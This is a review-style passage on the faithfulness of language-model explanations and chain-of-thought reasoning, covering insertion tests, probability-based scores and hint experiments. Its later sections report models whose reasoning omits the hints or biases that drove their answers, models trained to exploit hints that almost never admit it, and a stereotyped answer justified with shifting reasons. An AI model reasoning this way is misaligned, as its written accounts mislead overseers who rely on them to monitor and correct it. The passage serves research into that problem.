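Both versions had the same number of examples, so the improvement came from the examples' quality. With CoS-E explanations in its prompt, GPT-3 reproduced a recurring misspelling from the dataset, "rivers flow trough valleys".

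However, all three raters accepted only 46.3% of the explanations for commonsense questions and 31.5% of those for inference. When GPT-3 wrote five explanations per example, at least one satisfied all three raters for 79.5% of the commonsense questions and 51.2% of the inference examples. The researchers then trained a filter on people's yes-or-no judgements to pick out acceptable explanations, so people only had to judge explanations, not write them.

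These results concern the plausibility of the explanations. GPT-3 was given the correct answer to each question and asked to explain it, as the e-SNLI workers had been. The researchers supplied the answers because raters in a pilot study tended to give lower ratings to explanations of answers they disagreed with. They also found that GPT-3 could write competitive explanations of the correct answers to questions it had got wrong by itself. Such explanations cannot describe how GPT-3 reached the correct answer, because it had reached a different one.

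### Before or after the answer

A prompted model can answer and explain in either of the two orders that Camburu and colleagues tried in 2018. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) writes them as $y \oplus \varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon \oplus y$, where $y$ is the answer, $\varepsilon$ is the explanation and $\oplus$ joins two texts. An explanation that follows the answer is post hoc, while one that precedes it is a chain of thought, a series of written steps that leads up to the answer. As in WT5, each word can depend only on the input and what is already written, so a chain of thought can influence the answer but a post-hoc explanation cannot.

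Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish explanatory faithfulness from causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the explanation, which is possible only if the explanation comes first. A post-hoc explanation can still be accurate, just as a person can correctly report a decision afterwards. A chain of thought can influence the answer but omit the factors that shaped the chain of thought itself.

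A chain of thought may also have no effect on the answer. A prompted model still has the whole question available when it writes its answer, whereas the second network in the e-SNLI pipeline received only the explanation. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that tested whether the answers of Anthropic's Claude models depended on their reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or paraphrasing it. If a model gives the same answer despite a mistake added to a step, the answer probably did not depend on that step. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

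### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that the reasoning behind a model's prediction is usually unknown. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) got around this by creating a reason. They inserted words into an input until the prediction changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned any of those words.

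In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicts "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. Adding "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis changes the prediction to "contradiction", but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", is still about height.

The models were small T5 networks trained on human explanations, in the four designs that Hase and colleagues had compared. Atanasova and colleagues tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words suggested by another network. Depending on the design, they found a word that changed the prediction but wasn't mentioned in the explanation for 31% to 37% of e-SNLI examples, 49% to 59% of CoS-E examples and 43% to 52% of ComVE examples. They warn against reading these figures as the overall share of unfaithful explanations,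 because they were searching for failures and tried many insertions per example.

Of the four designs, the one that writes one explanation per answer had the best leakage-adjusted simulatability in the earlier experiments, but here it had the highest failure rate on e-SNLI and ComVE. Evidently, an explanation can help an observer predict the label without mentioning what would change the label.

In a second test, the researchers turned the model's explanation into a new input. For one pair labelled "neutral", the explanation was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, the model predicted "entailment" rather than "neutral", contradicting its explanation. On ComVE, up to 40% of the explanations failed a similar test.

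The insertion test has two weaknesses. First, an inserted word may change the prediction indirectly, for example by making the model rely more on some other word, and a correct explanation might then mention that other word instead. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be rare. Second, Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model can pass by repeating the entire input as its explanation. Such an explanation includes every inserted word but doesn't show which words mattered.

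### Accounting for probabilities and length

Siegel and colleagues therefore measured whether explanations mention important insertions more often than unimportant ones. They also objected to counting only changes of label. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% may change the prediction, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not, although its effect is far larger. They measured the effect as half the total change in the probabilities:

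$$\text{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

$P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of label $x$ before and after the insertion. For example, an insertion might change the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The changes are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the effect is 0.5. The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the effect and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It is 0 if mentions are unrelated to effects.

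The table gives results for the largest version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with 20 human explanations in its prompt. The failure rate is the share of label-changing insertions that the explanation did not mention.

| Dataset | Explanation after the answer: failure rate | Explanation after the answer: correlation | Explanation before the answer: failure rate | Explanation before the answer: correlation |
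|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 | 37.2% | 0.304 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 | 28.8% | 0.038 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 | 69.2% | 0.238 |

ECQA has the lowest failure rates but also the lowest correlations. Its explanations tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention most insertions whether or not these affect the answer. Writing the explanation before the answer raised the correlation only on ComVE. A chain of thought can influence the answer, but that alone did not make it a more accurate account of what the answer depended on.

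A larger study, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), found a flaw in the correlation score too. Suppose a model mentions 60% of the insertions that change its prediction and 20% of those that do not. If half of all insertions change the prediction, the correlation (using only whether the label changed) is 0.41. If only 1.4% do, as with one model on ComVE, the correlation falls to 0.12, although the model mentions each kind of insertion at the same rate as before. When important insertions are rare, the score mostly penalises mentions of unimportant ones, which favours short explanations.

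The proposed replacement, F-AUROC, treats the explanation as a detector of important words. It combines the two mention rates across prompts that ask for shorter or longer explanations, and it does not depend on how common important insertions are. A score of 0.5 means mentions carry no information, and a score of 1 means perfect detection. With a single prompt, the model in the example would score 0.70 in both cases.

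The study covered 75 models from 13 families, and within each family the larger models scored higher. Some failures were still striking, including one by a 72-billion-parameter model. The premise described an old man sweeping the ground, and the hypothesis was that he is outdoors. Adding "greyish" before "building" in the premise changed the model's prediction from "neutral", with 99.8% confidence, to "entailment", with 93.8% confidence. The model's explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

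Siegel and colleagues caution that these are ordinary commonsense tasks, where an accurate model's real reasons will often be ones people approve of, so an explanation can be both plausible and faithful. The trend might not hold where a model relies on something people would reject. The test also counts any mention of the word, even in an explanation that makes no sense.

### A new test of training on rationales

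Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, trained language models on customer data to predict behaviour such as whether a shopper will redeem a coupon. These predictions can rest on real reasons, unlike the artificial ones supplied by random adjectives, because a customer who has often redeemed coupons will probably redeem the next. Some of the models also learned from about 104,000 examples with a written rationale before the decision. This updates the older method, but a machine generated the rationales.

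They then compared predictions read immediately from the model's probability of "yes" with predictions the same model made after writing a rationale of two to four sentences. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a customer who acted ranks above one who did not, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The immediate predictions ranked customers better in 12 of 13 comparisons. For the model trained on rationales, AUC on grocery coupons fell from 0.721 to 0.584 when it wrote a rationale first.

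When a rationale came first, this model relied less on the best evidence, the customer's past redemption rate. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with that rate without a rationale and 0.31 after one. Only 17% of the rationales explicitly mentioned the rate. According to Kraisingkorn and colleagues, the rationales tended to give a sensible-sounding account of the decision instead of the pattern the model had learned.

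The training rationales had a related problem. The model that wrote them was given the correct labels, and for customers who did not act, about half of its drafts gave a disqualifying reason that was not true of the customer. The researchers removed these drafts by requiring every cited fact to appear in the prompt.

They advise companies to take the prediction first and generate the rationale afterwards, which protects the prediction's accuracy. But a rationale that still left out the redemption rate would poorly explain a prediction that relied heavily on it. The study comes from a company, covers only retail tasks, and measures accuracy instead of faithfulness, so it is indirect evidence about models trained on human explanations.

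### Biased prompts and unmentioned hints

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions a cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks. The cue was either a prompt in which the correct answer to every example was "(A)" or a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and nearly all of the drop came from answers that matched the cue. The researchers read 426 explanations of these cue-matching wrong answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

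One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Normally, Claude's reasoning was that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, so the sentence is plausible. When the answer to every example was "(A)" and "(A)" meant "implausible" for this question, the reasoning became that "eighteen" probably refers to a yard line in American football or to golf. The final answer follows from that claim, so the chain of thought may well have influenced it. But the chain of thought does not show why the claim changed, much as a rationale may not show why a selector picked convincing words.

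Turpin and colleagues also tested for social stereotypes by swapping the evidence between two people. In one story, a Black man and a White woman approach the narrator, one fidgeting with their pockets and the other asking about prices. When asked who was trying to buy drugs, GPT-3.5 chose the Black man in both versions, citing his questions about prices in one and his fidgeting in the other. Either explanation might seem plausible on its own, but the answer should have changed with the swap if it had been based on behaviour.

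*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks even without planted cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time.

Researchers hoped for better results from reasoning models, which learn through trial and reward to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 by giving them hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including one supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint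 were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Anthropic also rewarded Claude for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its written reasoning and so mention hints more often. Mentions increased at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, training rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. Models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

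In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) are more optimistic. In their test, R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. The improvement is large, but they measured only this aspect of faithfulness.

R1's rate varies too much between tests for a single figure to describe it. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Both R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from early 2025, so these percentages may not hold for newer models.

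### How an incomplete chain of thought can still be evidence

A chain of thought that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues in its subtitle that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to try option C first, and the model then derives C by a correct calculation. The calculation may be a real part of how the model reached the answer, even though the reader does not learn why it tried C first.

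This defence does not cover every case. Anthropic describes a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint pointing to fish, a wrong answer. The model argues at length that fish increases the risk and never mentions the hint. The omission is misleading because a reader would think the argument was the reason for the model's answer.

Someone who reads chains of thought to find misconduct can also learn much more from an admission than from the lack of one. Suppose a model uses a hint in half of all cases, mentions it in 25% of those and never mentions a hint it did not use. A mention then proves that the model used the hint. Without a mention, the probability that it used the hint is still 0.375 divided by 0.875, or 43%, only slightly below the original 50%.

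Whether a written explanation reflects a model's real reasoning also depends on whether the task requires written steps. Anthropic notes that its multiple-choice questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid writing down its real reasoning. A model that can answer immediately may write steps unrelated to how it reached the answer, but one that has to carry out a long calculation in text leaves intermediate results that a reader can check.

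Some researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can oversee a model through its reasoning. According to *Lie to Me*, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out key factors, and monitorability varies sharply between model families.
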